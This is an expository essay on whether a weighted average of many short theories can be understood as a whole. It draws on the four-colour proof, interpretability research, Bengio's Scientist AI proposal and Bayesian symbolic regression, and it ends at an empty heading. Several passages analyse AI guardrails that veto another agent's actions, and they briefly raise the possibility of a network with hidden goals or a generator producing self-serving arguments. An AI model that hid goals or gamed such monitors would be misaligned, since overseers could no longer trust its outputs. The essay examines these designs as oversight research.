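# Whether a weighted mixture of many short theories can be understood as a whole

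## What a posterior over theories is, and what it means to survey one

Bayesian model averaging makes predictions from many candidate theories rather than only the best one. A statistician gives each theory a weight based on how plausible it was at the start and how well it fits the evidence, then averages the theories' predictions using those weights. Statisticians have applied the method to regression equations, causal graphs and evolutionary trees.

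A posterior over theories is also part of a proposed design for safer AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which a world model generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine answers questions. Part of the appeal is the hope that the theories would be short enough for people to read. But people would be relying on the average of the theories rather than on any single one, and an average of ten thousand readable theories might be unreadable.

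### From a prior to a prediction

A hypothesis, or theory (the two words are interchangeable here), is one candidate account of the data that assigns probabilities to observations. Before any data come in, each hypothesis H has a prior weight P(H). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests letting the prior depend on length: write the hypothesis in some fixed language, count its description length L in bits, and set

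P(H) ∝ 2^(−L)

Each extra bit in a theory's length halves its starting weight. A theory that takes 30 bits to write therefore starts with 1/1,024 the weight of one that takes 20, and it can end up with more weight only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable as the shorter one does. But this penalty applies to each theory separately, and each extra bit also allows up to twice as many theories, so a preference for short theories does not guarantee that only a few theories will matter.

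The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data D. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. The weights that come out are the posterior, and the hypothesis with the largest weight is the top theory, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP hypothesis. To answer a question x, one averages over the lot:

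P(y | x, D) = Σ P(H | D) × P(y | x, H)

This is the mixture prediction. Its name in statistics is the posterior predictive.

Bengio argues for keeping more than the top theory because a system built on one explanation can be confidently wrong about something important. Ordinary training methods, he says, tend to settle on one explanation that fits the data and ignore others that fit equally well. More data will shrink the set of plausible theories, in general exponentially, but not necessarily to one. If the observations do not cover all the possible interventions, several causal models can remain compatible with even unlimited data.

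The mixture formula hides an assumption, which is that the question x carries no information about which theory is true. Often it does carry some. If the hypotheses differ in how probable they make the situation that the question describes, the weights have to change before the averaging starts:

P(H | x, D) ∝ P(H | D) × P(x | H)

Bengio uses weights of this kind in P(H | harm, a, c, D), the probability of a hypothesis H given the data D and the supposition that action a in context c causes harm. Such weights make the mixture harder to understand, because there is no single list of them to learn.

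### Three rules and an alarm

Suppose a building's alarm goes off on some nights, and each night a caretaker notes whether the door is open (A), whether the lights are on (B) and whether the lift is running (C). So far, all three have been true on every night the alarm went off and false on every other night, so her records fit three simple hypotheses equally well. "Alarm if and only if A" has weight 0.40, "alarm if and only if B" has 0.35, and "alarm if and only if C" has 0.25. The differences in weight come from the prior.

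On any night, the mixture's probability of an alarm is the total weight of the rules that predict one. There are eight possible nights.

| What holds | Mixture's probability of an alarm | Above one half? | Top theory (rule A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no | no alarm |
| C only | 0.25 | no | no alarm |
| B only | 0.35 | no | no alarm |
| A only | 0.40 | no | alarm |
| B and C | 0.60 | yes | no alarm |
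| A and C | 0.65 | yes | alarm |
| A and B | 0.75 | yes | alarm |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | yes | alarm |

The probability exceeds one half exactly when at least two of the three features hold, a rule that none of the hypotheses contains. If the caretaker predicts an alarm whenever the mixture is above one half, she will disagree with the top theory on two of the eight nights: the one when the door is open but neither other feature holds, and the one when the door is shut but both other features hold.

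She is right to follow the mixture. If one of the three rules is true and all eight kinds of night are equally common, she can expect to be correct 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she follows rule A. Yet the posterior gives no weight to "at least two" as an account of how the alarm works, so the best available rule for predicting the alarm is one she is certain is false. Anyone who saw that pattern in the mixture's verdicts and took it for one of the theories in the mixture would have misunderstood the mixture.

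The weights can mislead as well. Rule A carries 0.40 and rule C only 0.25, but all three rules have the same influence on whether the verdict is above or below one half, because each decides it when the other two disagree and has no effect when they agree. Had the weights been 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the verdict would have followed A every night. The rules are the same in both cases, so someone who had read all three but did not know the weights could not tell which pattern to expect.

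A question can also include evidence. The caretaker hears the alarm, sees that the door is open and the lights are off, and wonders whether the lift is running. In this example, the lift runs on half of all nights, regardless of the door and the lights. Rule A made the alarm certain, rule B made it impossible, and rule C gave it an even chance. Multiplying each weight by the probability its rule gave the alarm, then rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, changes them from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.76, 0 and 0.24. The probability that the lift is running is then 0.62, and rule B contributes nothing to this answer even though it held over a third of the original weight.

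The three rules show that a mixture can follow a pattern that none of its parts contains. They do not show that such a mixture is beyond understanding, because this one is easy to describe. Its pattern is "at least two of three", and its exact probabilities come from adding 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C.

### Counting the theories that matter

Three hypotheses are easy to keep in mind. A posterior may contain thousands, most of them with next to no weight, so the raw count is a poor guide to how many a person would have to think about. A better guide is the effective number of hypotheses, the exponential of the posterior's entropy:

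N = exp(−Σ P(H | D) × ln P(H | D))

It gives the number of equally weighted hypotheses that would be as spread out as the actual ones. For the caretaker's weights it is 2.95, just short of the maximum of 3.

If the top theory of 951 has weight 0.95 and the other 950 share the remaining 0.05 equally, the effective number of theories is about 1.7. If the top theory instead has weight 0.05 and the others have 0.001 each, the effective number is about 822. In this second posterior the top theory is still fifty times heavier than any other, so a report could accurately call it the "most probable explanation" while leaving out 95 per cent of the weight that determines the answer.

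The figure measures how the weight is spread, which is not quite the same as how hard the mixture is to follow. If eight hundred theories make the same forecast for tomorrow's weather, the mixture makes that forecast too. A theory can also matter a great deal while adding almost nothing to N. Under the safety test that Bengio describes, one sufficiently plausible hypothesis that predicts serious harm is enough to rule out an action.

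### Surveying a proof

Philosophers of mathematics ran into a related problem in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two adjacent regions share one. The strategy for proving it is easy to follow. One supposes that some map needs five colours, takes the smallest such map, and shows that it must contain at least one configuration from a list called the "unavoidable set". One then shows that every configuration on the list is "reducible", meaning that one can remove it, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and swap colours until the ​configuration fits back in without a fifth (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a handful of configurations, and eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake.

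Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof on the same plan in 1976, but their list had about 1,500 cases. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, puts the checking at 1,200 hours of computer time. The general plan was clear and each check was a routine calculation, but there were too many checks for a person to work through.

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are convincing, formalisable and surveyable. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Tymoczko accepts that the four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable but denies that it is surveyable, since no person could verify the calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians trust the computer instead, based on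 experience with computers. He concludes that they know the theorem in something like the way physicists know the result of an experiment.

Secco and Pereira make the fair complaint that Tymoczko uses "survey" in two senses, sometimes meaning to take in a proof at a glance and sometimes meaning to verify it step by step. They propose to clarify the term with the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the capacity to verify the steps, and global surveyability, the capacity to grasp why those steps suffice for the theorem. Tymoczko conceded that a full printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians, which suggests that verifying the steps would not have helped them grasp why the steps suffice.

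His critics mostly attacked the conclusion about experiments. Paul Teller replied that an inability to follow a proof casts doubt on whether anyone has verified it, but not on whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker held that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether people or machines do it. Teller's point applies to mixtures with little adjustment. Surveyability concerns what people can check, so a posterior that nobody can survey is still a posterior, and its predictions may be excellent.

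Surveyability also seems to be a matter of degree. E. R. Swart, whom Secco and Pereira cite, observed that proofs by cases range from those with few enough cases to test in one's head to those that are hopeless without a machine, and that all have the same logical form. Shortening the list of cases makes a proof surveyable only if the list becomes short enough for a person to check. In 1996 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas cut the four-colour cases from about 1,500 to 633, but five years later Calude reported that still nobody had verified any of the computer proofs by hand.

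One might reply that nobody needs to survey the whole mixture to trust it. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not trust some software too. Appel had made a similar defence in 1984, arguing that a sceptical reader could write her own program, type in the inputs and run the check again. Replication is a good answer to the worry about mistakes, and Bayesian calculations can be replicated in the same way. But Thurston (1994) thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness. He attributed it to a desire for human understanding of a proof, which replication does not satisfy. For a mixture of theories, the corresponding worry is that people could confirm that the average is correct and still have no idea what it will be next time.

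### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

Machine learning researchers have their own terms for this. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people who called their models "interpretable" meant several different things, and he distinguished some of them. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, or can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for example whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this scheme to classify decision trees and fitted equations.

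A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton says that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. In a case close to the present question, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) says that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the model's decision by thought alone. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable, but a decomposable model is simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole.

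Simulatability and decomposability also call for different tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) showed people formulas and tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. The study used its own questions because no standard protocol existed for measuring either property.

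A posterior over short theories is decomposable almost by construction, because each theory makes sense by itself and each weight has a definite meaning. In one respect it does better than a linear model, because a theory such as "Alarm if and only if A" makes the same claim whatever other theories are on the list. In a linear model, the meaning of one part can depend on the others. Lipton notes, for example, that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. The procedure is also transparent, as long as someone computes Bayes' rule rather than training a neural network to approximate the result.

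A mixture is hard for a person to simulate. Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, and decision trees show why. A tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endpoints, but any single prediction passes through only ten questions, so a person can follow one prediction through a tree too large to memorise. In a mixture, every theory with appreciable weight contributes to every answer, so a thousand such theories require a thousand predictions. There is less work when the weight is concentrated. If twenty theories hold 95 per cent of it, their predictions alone fix the probability to within 0.05.

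### From readable parts to a readable whole

"Understanding the mixture" could mean at least three things. The least demanding is reading one hypothesis, which means stating what it claims and working out what it predicts. Tracing one answer is harder, because a person must explain a particular number by saying which hypotheses raised it, which lowered it, and how much weight each had. Anticipating the whole means knowing roughly what the mixture will answer to a new question before doing the calculation, and knowing where its answers change. For the purpose of checking an AI system, a whole is surveyable when people can anticipate it well enough to notice that something has gone wrong.

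Someone can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. The caretaker can trace the 0.60 on a night when the lights are on and the lift is running, since it is 0.35 plus 0.25, but she could trace answers this way for years without noticing the "at least two" pattern. Her colleague might spot the pattern from the mixture's verdicts without ever seeing the rules, and he would then predict every verdict correctly until the weights changed. Suppose the rules allow for a faulty alarm and are each wrong one night in ten. One night the alarm sounds with only the door open. That observation is nine times as probable under rule A as under either rival, so A's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.86, the effective number of hypotheses falls from 2.95 to 1.66, and from then on the mixture's verdicts match A's. The colleague's pattern now fails whenever A disagrees with both other rules, and he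 could not have predicted this from the pattern alone.

The hope behind readable theories is that a mixture is surveyable if every hypothesis in it is readable. Justifying that inference requires facts about how the theories combine, because a whole does not always share the properties of its parts. A floor made entirely of blue tiles is blue, but a wall can be too heavy to lift with one hand even if every brick in it is light enough. Inferring that the whole has a property only because every part has it is called the fallacy of composition.

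A mixture of theories can be easier or harder to survey as a whole than the individual theories in it. A thousand jagged curves, each tedious to describe, can average out to a straight line, which is easier to understand than any of them. But if a thousand short theories share the weight and disagree in no particular pattern, a person may have to work out a thousand predictions to know what their average will be. Whether a given posterior is easier or harder to survey than its parts depends on how many theories share the weight and whether their disagreements form a pattern that someone could describe, neither of which we can learn by reading the theories one at a time.

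## The Scientist AI proposal

The caretaker can work out her mixture prediction by adding two or three numbers. Nobody could do the sum for the system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, because there are too many possible theories about the world to list. Their design replaces both the list and the sum with neural networks. A person could read the theories it generates, but not the network that produces its answers.

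### From observations to an answer

The world model generates theories to explain the observations it receives. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, joined into a causal model. A causal model is a graph with arrows from direct causes to their effects, so an arrow might run from "it rained last night" to "the grass is wet". The rule that links a statement to its direct causes is called a mechanism. A theory of everything the system has observed would be enormous, so each sample from the world model describes only a piece of a causal model. It gives a few statements, whether they are true, and which of them cause which.

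The world model should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior weight, so a theory with 2 per cent of the posterior should appear about once in fifty samples. Bengio and colleagues plan to build on GFlowNets, networks trained to sample objects in proportion to a score, to avoid the sum over all theories that Bayes' rule seems to require. The score here is the prior times the likelihood, which depends only on the theory being scored.

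The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question X, including any context, and a possible answer Y, and returns a probability for Y. Ideally this probability is the mixture prediction. Its training examples can come from the world model, which can generate as many imaginary situations as the developers have the computing power for. Once trained, the network answers quickly without going back through the theories. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

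The proposal needs a neural network because even a single theory can be hard to use. A theory may specify how often rain wets the grass, but finding the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet requires adding up all the other ways grass gets wet, including ones not mentioned in the question, such as snow, sleet and sprinklers. Averaging over theories makes the sum even longer. Other methods draw new samples for every question, which can be slow and inaccurate, whereas a trained network does most of the computation in advance.

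Bengio and colleagues compare the two components to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network such as AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human players. They argue from this that a system can learn how the world works from much less data than it would need to learn to answer questions directly. The comparison also illustrates the difficulty with readability, because someone who has read the rules knows which moves are legal but still cannot say why AlphaGo chose a particular one.

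Even when a person can read a theory, the weight beside it may have come from the unreadable network. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability that the theory gave to the data, and for a large theory this is another sum that nobody can do exactly. In the proposal, the inference machine could estimate this sum. Theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out would then tend to get estimates that are too low, and would lose weight. The proposal treats this as a reason for the system to use chemistry for large molecules when the equations of quantum physics would take too long to solve.

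Researchers had tried these sampling methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The short-term plan was therefore to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses and estimate risks.

### Why short theories might be readable

The prior penalises long theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect the theories that survive to look like human science, with concise causal mechanisms written in mathematics or plain language. They also expect the prior to favour a world model made of many small, specialised mechanisms, each linking only a few variables. They argue that such a model would be much easier to interpret than one large neural network and could predict at least as well.

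A short theory can be hard to read, just as very compact computer code can be. Bengio seems to have recognised this in 2024, when he suggested training the system to prefer hypotheses that it can translate into natural language and back with little error. He added that if a theory as a whole is hard to translate, its concepts could still be interpretable, even where the relationships between them are too complicated to put into words.

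Bengio has another reason to expect theories that people can understand. A published theory has a short description, because the system can refer to the paper instead of spelling the theory out. New theories that build on existing concepts can be shortened in part the same way. This should keep the system close to human ideas, but it also makes length a worse measure of how hard a theory is to understand, since a reference to a quantum chemistry paper takes very few bits even though the paper may take a reader years to understand.

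A person may understand every mechanism in a theory and still not know what a thousand of them will do together, so even a single theory can be hard to understand as a whole before it is averaged with others. The individual parts may not be simple either. The proposal allows a theory to include the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor. This is described as a last resort, since so many parameters would make the theory long, but the system might need it wherever no compact explanation exists.

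### Two gaps between the theories and the answer

Bengio and colleagues write that the intuitive and often more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", as it does when we question human experts. A physicist, for example, may know the equations for flowing water and still rely on quick judgements about it that she cannot put into words. They aimed to let users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation, much as scientists question one another's claims in peer review, but had not built a system that does this.

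Two gaps, with different causes, separate the readable theories from the network's output. The averaging gap is between the theories and their exact average. A person could read every theory and still be unable to anticipate the mixture prediction. The approximation gap is between the exact average and what the network returns. Suppose someone trains an inference machine on the caretaker's three rules, and it gives a 0.57 probability of an alarm on a night when the lights are on and the lift is running. Rules B and C account for a probability of 0.60. The 0.03 difference comes from the network's imperfect training, so none of the rules can explain it.

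More computing power should narrow the approximation gap, because the mixture prediction is the unique best solution to the proposed training objective. It would not narrow the averaging gap, which would remain even if the network matched that prediction exactly.

A perfect network would still be unreadable, but people could use the theories to explain why its answers were right, though not how it had arrived at them. This may be enough for someone who only wants to check a forecast. It is less reassuring for someone who fears that the network has hidden goals, since a network could be accurate on nearly every question and wrong on the few that matter most. The proposal suggests putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and being more cautious when the intervals are wide. This would help people allow for the network's errors but would not explain them.

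The system's own explanations could help with both gaps but could also mislead. Under the proposal, the system would spend extra time on a hard question, generating short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about the answer. Each explanation's score would depend on how probable its statements are together. But an explanation can be coherent and probable even if the theory behind it contributed almost nothing to the answer, so users would also need to know how much the answer depended on that theory.

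### Are Bayesian networks any more legible?

One objection, made on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, is that Bayesian networks are no more legible than ordinary ones. The term "Bayesian network" has two meanings, and the objection is stronger against one than the other.

A weighted mixture of theories can mean a neural network with uncertain weights. Such a system keeps a probability distribution over the values of its millions of weights, rather than one value for each. Every hypothesis in the mixture is then an unreadable neural network, and averaging them does not produce anything readable. The objection is correct about these systems, but Bengio and colleagues propose a different design, in which one network generates a distribution over causal models. They point out that most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods tried to represent a distribution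 over network weights. They were contrasting their design with earlier research, not replying to LessWrong, but the distinction answers this version of the objection because people would read the theories that the network writes and could ignore its weights.

In its more common sense, a Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. This is close to what the Scientist AI's world model generates, so the objection applies more directly. A graph of ten thousand variables with names like "node 4117" would be about as opaque as a neural network. The proposal's defence is that its variables are statements in natural language and that each has only a few direct causes. That would make the graph decomposable, in Lipton's sense that each part has an intuitive meaning, but a very large graph would still not be simulatable. Whatever the graphs look like, the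 answers would still come from the inference machine, which is an ordinary neural network.

### An alarm from 2 per cent of the weight

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. The world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and the inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action would break it. The guardrail blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues also consider a stricter policy of blocking any action that would be harmful under even one sufficiently plausible interpretation.

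Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes adding a new compound to the supply to protect the pipes. Theories with 98 per cent of the posterior weight put the probability of serious harm at 0.001. Theories with the other 2 per cent, according to which the compound dissolves lead from old pipes, put it at 0.9. The mixture's probability of harm is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.018 + 0.00098 ≈ 0.019

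With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the compound. About 95 per cent of the probability of harm comes from theories with 2 per cent of the posterior weight. An engineer who asks why the compound was blocked might receive a careful summary of the theories that hold the other 98 per cent. The summary would give the risk as 0.001 and omit lead, so she could reasonably conclude that the guardrail had malfunctioned.

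Showing her a random sample of theories would not be much better. If the system draws twenty from the posterior, there is a 67 per cent chance that none mentions lead. It would have to draw 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

Leaving out 2 per cent of the weight can change a probability by at most 0.02. A change of that size would hardly matter for most forecasts, but it is twice the threshold here.

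The system is safer if it keeps many theories, including improbable ones that warn of a danger, but people can read only so many. If the system shortens the list by dropping the least probable theories, it will drop the ones about lead before most others.

The tension is weaker when the engineer wants to understand only one decision. The system can keep all its theories and rank them by how much each contributed to the probability of harm. To do this, it assumes that the action causes harm and reweights the theories accordingly, much as the caretaker's weights changed when she heard the alarm.

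Suppose that one theory about lead holds 2 per cent of the posterior, and that 980 other theories share the remaining 98 per cent equally. The effective number of hypotheses is then about 942. If we assume that harm occurs, the share of the theory about lead rises to 95 per cent and the effective number falls to about 1.7, so an explanation of the veto could fit in a paragraph. But this ranking of the theories applies to only one question. After reading the reasons for a hundred vetoes, the engineer might still be unable to predict the next one.

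### Searching for one theory that predicts harm

In his 2024 proposal, Bengio makes the decision itself depend on individual theories. The system looks for a hypothesis H that satisfies

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

The left-hand side is the probability that H is true and that action a in context c causes harm. It equals the weight of H times the probability of harm if H is true. If the system finds a hypothesis for which this product exceeds the threshold, it rejects the action. In the water example, the product is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the lead theory and 0.000001 for each of the 980 others.

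Bengio's reasoning is that the correct hypothesis, H*, should be among the plausible ones, so if H* predicts harm then at least one plausible hypothesis does. One can turn this into a bound. Suppose no hypothesis scores above t, and H* has a weight of at least w. The score of H* is its weight times the probability of harm under it, so

P(harm | H*, a, c) ≤ t / w

If t is 0.001 and w is 0.02, the true probability of harm is at most 0.05. This bound assumes that the correct hypothesis does not have a tiny weight, but it doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is correct. The search also has to be thorough enough to find any hypothesis above the threshold.

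The mixture's probability of harm is the sum of all the scores, so it is at least as large as any one of them. With the same threshold, the search can therefore never block an action that the mixture would allow. It can be stricter than the mixture only if its threshold is lower. The search's result also depends on how the weight is divided among theories, as three versions of the water example show.

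| Theories that predict harm (2% in total) | Other theories (98% in total) | Mixture's probability of harm | Highest score | Which theory has the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one with 2% | 980 with 0.1% each | 0.019 | 0.018 | the one that predicts harm |
| twenty with 0.1% each | 980 with 0.1% each | 0.019 | 0.0009 | any of the twenty |
| twenty with 0.1% each | one with 98% | 0.019 | 0.00098 | the one that puts harm at 0.001 |

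With a threshold of 0.01, the mixture blocks the compound in all three cases, but the search blocks it only when one theory holds the whole 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would make the search block it every time. In the last case, however, a system that reported the highest-scoring theory would report the one under which the compound is almost certainly safe. At that threshold, a theory holding 98 per cent of the weight would also trigger a veto whenever it put the probability of harm above roughly 1 in 2,000.

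When the search does find a theory about lead, the veto is easier to understand. The engineer can read one claim and ask a chemist about it, who may be able to refute it. She should also see that the theory's weight is only 0.02, because a vivid account of lead poisoning might otherwise convince her it is likely.

Reading the theory also helps with one of the errors that Bengio worries about. The network may treat an incorrect hypothesis as plausible, which makes the system too cautious, but a person who reads the hypothesis may notice the mistake. Bengio worries more that the network will give almost no weight to a hypothesis that deserves a lot. People are unlikely to catch this error by reading, because samples from the network are unlikely to include the hypothesis. He suggests searching beyond the hypotheses that the network currently favours and making sure that it considers every theory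 in the scientific literature, so that any plausible theory it still missed would be one that people had missed too.

Approvals are harder to explain than vetoes. One theory is enough to justify a veto, but to approve an action the system has to show that no theory exceeds the threshold. Bengio would prefer to do this with a mathematical proof, perhaps one that divides the hypotheses into groups and shows that no group contains a dangerous hypothesis. Like the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, it could have a plan that is easy to follow but too many cases for anyone to check. The engineer would then understand why the guardrail had blocked one compound but have to trust that another was safe, and a mistake about the second could poison people.

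### LawZero's generator and estimator

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since revised the design. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which gives the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments.

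In the 2025 design, the world model supplied theories and the inference machine learned to average over them. In the newer design, much of the causal knowledge is implicit in the estimator, and the generator extracts the parts relevant to a question. Fornasiere and colleagues call these parts "interpretable fragments of a world model". They say predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", which is a causal model whose variables are described in words. They expect this to make any goals harder to hide.

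*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, in which the corresponding components are called the Predictor and the Explainer. Given a question, the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements whose truth is unknown, sometimes arranged in a chain or a graph. The Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true and uses them to answer the question. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements, average the results, and return the statements along with the answer as an "explanation trace". The paper compares a trace to the sketch of a proof, which can give more confidence in a conjecture than an immediate guess.

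With this design, a person reads statements instead of whole theories. In the water example, let z be the statement "the compound dissolves lead from old pipes", and suppose that it is true in exactly the theories that make up the 2 per cent. Then

P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm | z) + P(not z) × P(harm | not z) = 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019

It no longer matters whether one theory or twenty make this claim. This helps because, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, many different programs can express the same causal model, so the number of theories may partly reflect how someone wrote them down. The engineer needs to read only one statement and a few probabilities to understand the veto.

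This works only if the theories that predict harm have a reason in common. If twenty theories predict harm for twenty unrelated reasons, the trace will be either long or incomplete. The Explainer also has to propose lead as a possible reason. Even then, the answer could be wrong if the system estimated it from twenty random draws of z's truth value. In two runs out of three, z would be false in every draw, and the estimated probability of harm would be 0.001.

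The design narrows the averaging gap for individual answers, since people have fewer things to combine. The approximation gap remains, because every probability in the trace, including the 0.02 for z, comes from a neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would discourage false explanations, because the probabilities of the statements feed into the final answer and the training objective penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. A rationale that does not support its conclusion should therefore be penalised. But they concede that the network could contain beliefs it cannot express as statements, and these would not appear in any trace.

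The 2026 paper also allows the Predictor to return an estimate directly, without using the Explainer, and compares this to fast, intuitive thinking. A direct estimate comes without a trace, so the promise that predictions must pass through a readable structure holds only if whoever deploys the system requires the slower method, which uses the Explainer.

The newer guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system acts or releases an answer with the probability if it does not. If the probability of harm without the new compound were 0.001 under every theory, adding the compound would multiply the odds of harm by about 19, even though theories with 98 per cent of the weight predict no increase.

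LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor as a "queryable" network of theories. In one example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" without giving a reason. Any explanation would have to come from the Explainer, which LawZero has left for future posts.

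LawZero's publications on the design contain arguments and plans but no test results for a working Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, describes it as a case resting on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The formal paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but does not give a finished algorithm. It suggests inspecting samples from the Explainer and checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they will evaluate each component at increasing scales.

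LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and one experimental study. In that study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models and found that the models could detect and locate the disturbance. The study did not involve a Scientist AI, and it did not test whether people can follow an explanation trace or predict what a guardrail will block.

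## Formulas fitted to data: averaging thousands of equations

Researchers in symbolic regression already run systems that weigh many short theories and average their predictions. A symbolic regression program searches for an equation that fits a table of measurements, choosing both the equation's form and its constants. Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues built a Bayesian version, described in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020), in which each hypothesis is an equation that fits on a line or two. They acknowledge that averaging such equations produces a model that people cannot interpret, even if they can interpret every individual equation.

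### How the machine scientist weighs an equation

The prior comes from equations that scientists have already written. As Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, describe it, the team collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people and counted how often each operation, such as addition or a logarithm, appeared. If an equation m contains the operation o a total of n_o times, its prior weight is

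P(m) ∝ exp(−Σ (α_o n_o + β_o n_o²))

The sum runs over the operations. The team chose α and β so that equations drawn from the prior contain each operation about as often as the Wikipedia formulas do, with about the same variation. Extra operations lower the weight, so the most probable equations before any data arrive have no operations, such as "y = a constant".

The data then enter through a score:

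S(m) = −ln P(D | m, θ) + ½(k + 1) ln N − ln P(m)

The first term is small when the equation fits the data well with its best constants, θ. The second is a penalty for fitting k constants, plus the unknown noise level, to N data points. The third is the penalty for the operations. An equation's posterior weight is proportional to exp(−S), so a lower score means more weight. The score is also a description length, the number of nats (about 1.44 bits each) needed to write down the equation and then the data given the equation.

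In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, a review of the method, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) stress that the penalty for constants is not arbitrary. It approximates averaging the fit over every value the constants could take. An equation with many constants may fit well at one setting and badly at most others, and the average includes both. With 100 data points, each extra constant adds 2.3 nats to the penalty, so it has to reduce the mean squared error by about 4.5 per cent to offset this, and by more if it brings a new operation with it.

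There are too many equations to score them all, so the program takes a random walk among them. It stores each equation as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. At each step it proposes to replace an operation, variable or constant, to add or remove an operation at the root, or to swap a small branch for another. Starting from θ₀x₁, it might propose θ₀ + x₁, θ₀x₁ + x₂ or θ₀ exp(x₂). It accepts any change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises the score by s nats with probability e^(−s). It adjusts these probabilities for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. In the long run, the walk visits each equation in proportion to its posterior weight.

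The program can predict y at a new point by taking a plain average of the predictions from the equations it has visited, each with its best-fitting constants. This average needs no further weighting, because equations with more weight already appear in it more often.

### What the top equation leaves out

Most users of symbolic regression want one equation, but Guimerà and Sales-Pardo warn that even the top equation usually has a posterior probability far below one. With 100 data points, a mean squared error 6 per cent larger lowers an equation's score by 3 nats. If 1,000 equations each score 3 nats below the best one, the best one has only 2 per cent of the posterior probability, even though it is twenty times as probable as any other.

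Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare predicting from the top equation alone to predicting a physical system's properties from its lowest-energy state alone. At any ordinary temperature, the system spends most of its time in other states, because there are so many of them. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show how much a reader loses by ignoring the other 98 per cent. If the 1,000 rival equations make nearly the same predictions as the top one, the reader loses very little.

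In one test, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x and added noise with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 50. When the noise was high, the machine scientist sometimes chose an equation simpler than the true line. That equation was wrong, but its error was very small compared with the noise, so knowing the true line would hardly have improved the predictions.

### When noise hides the true equation

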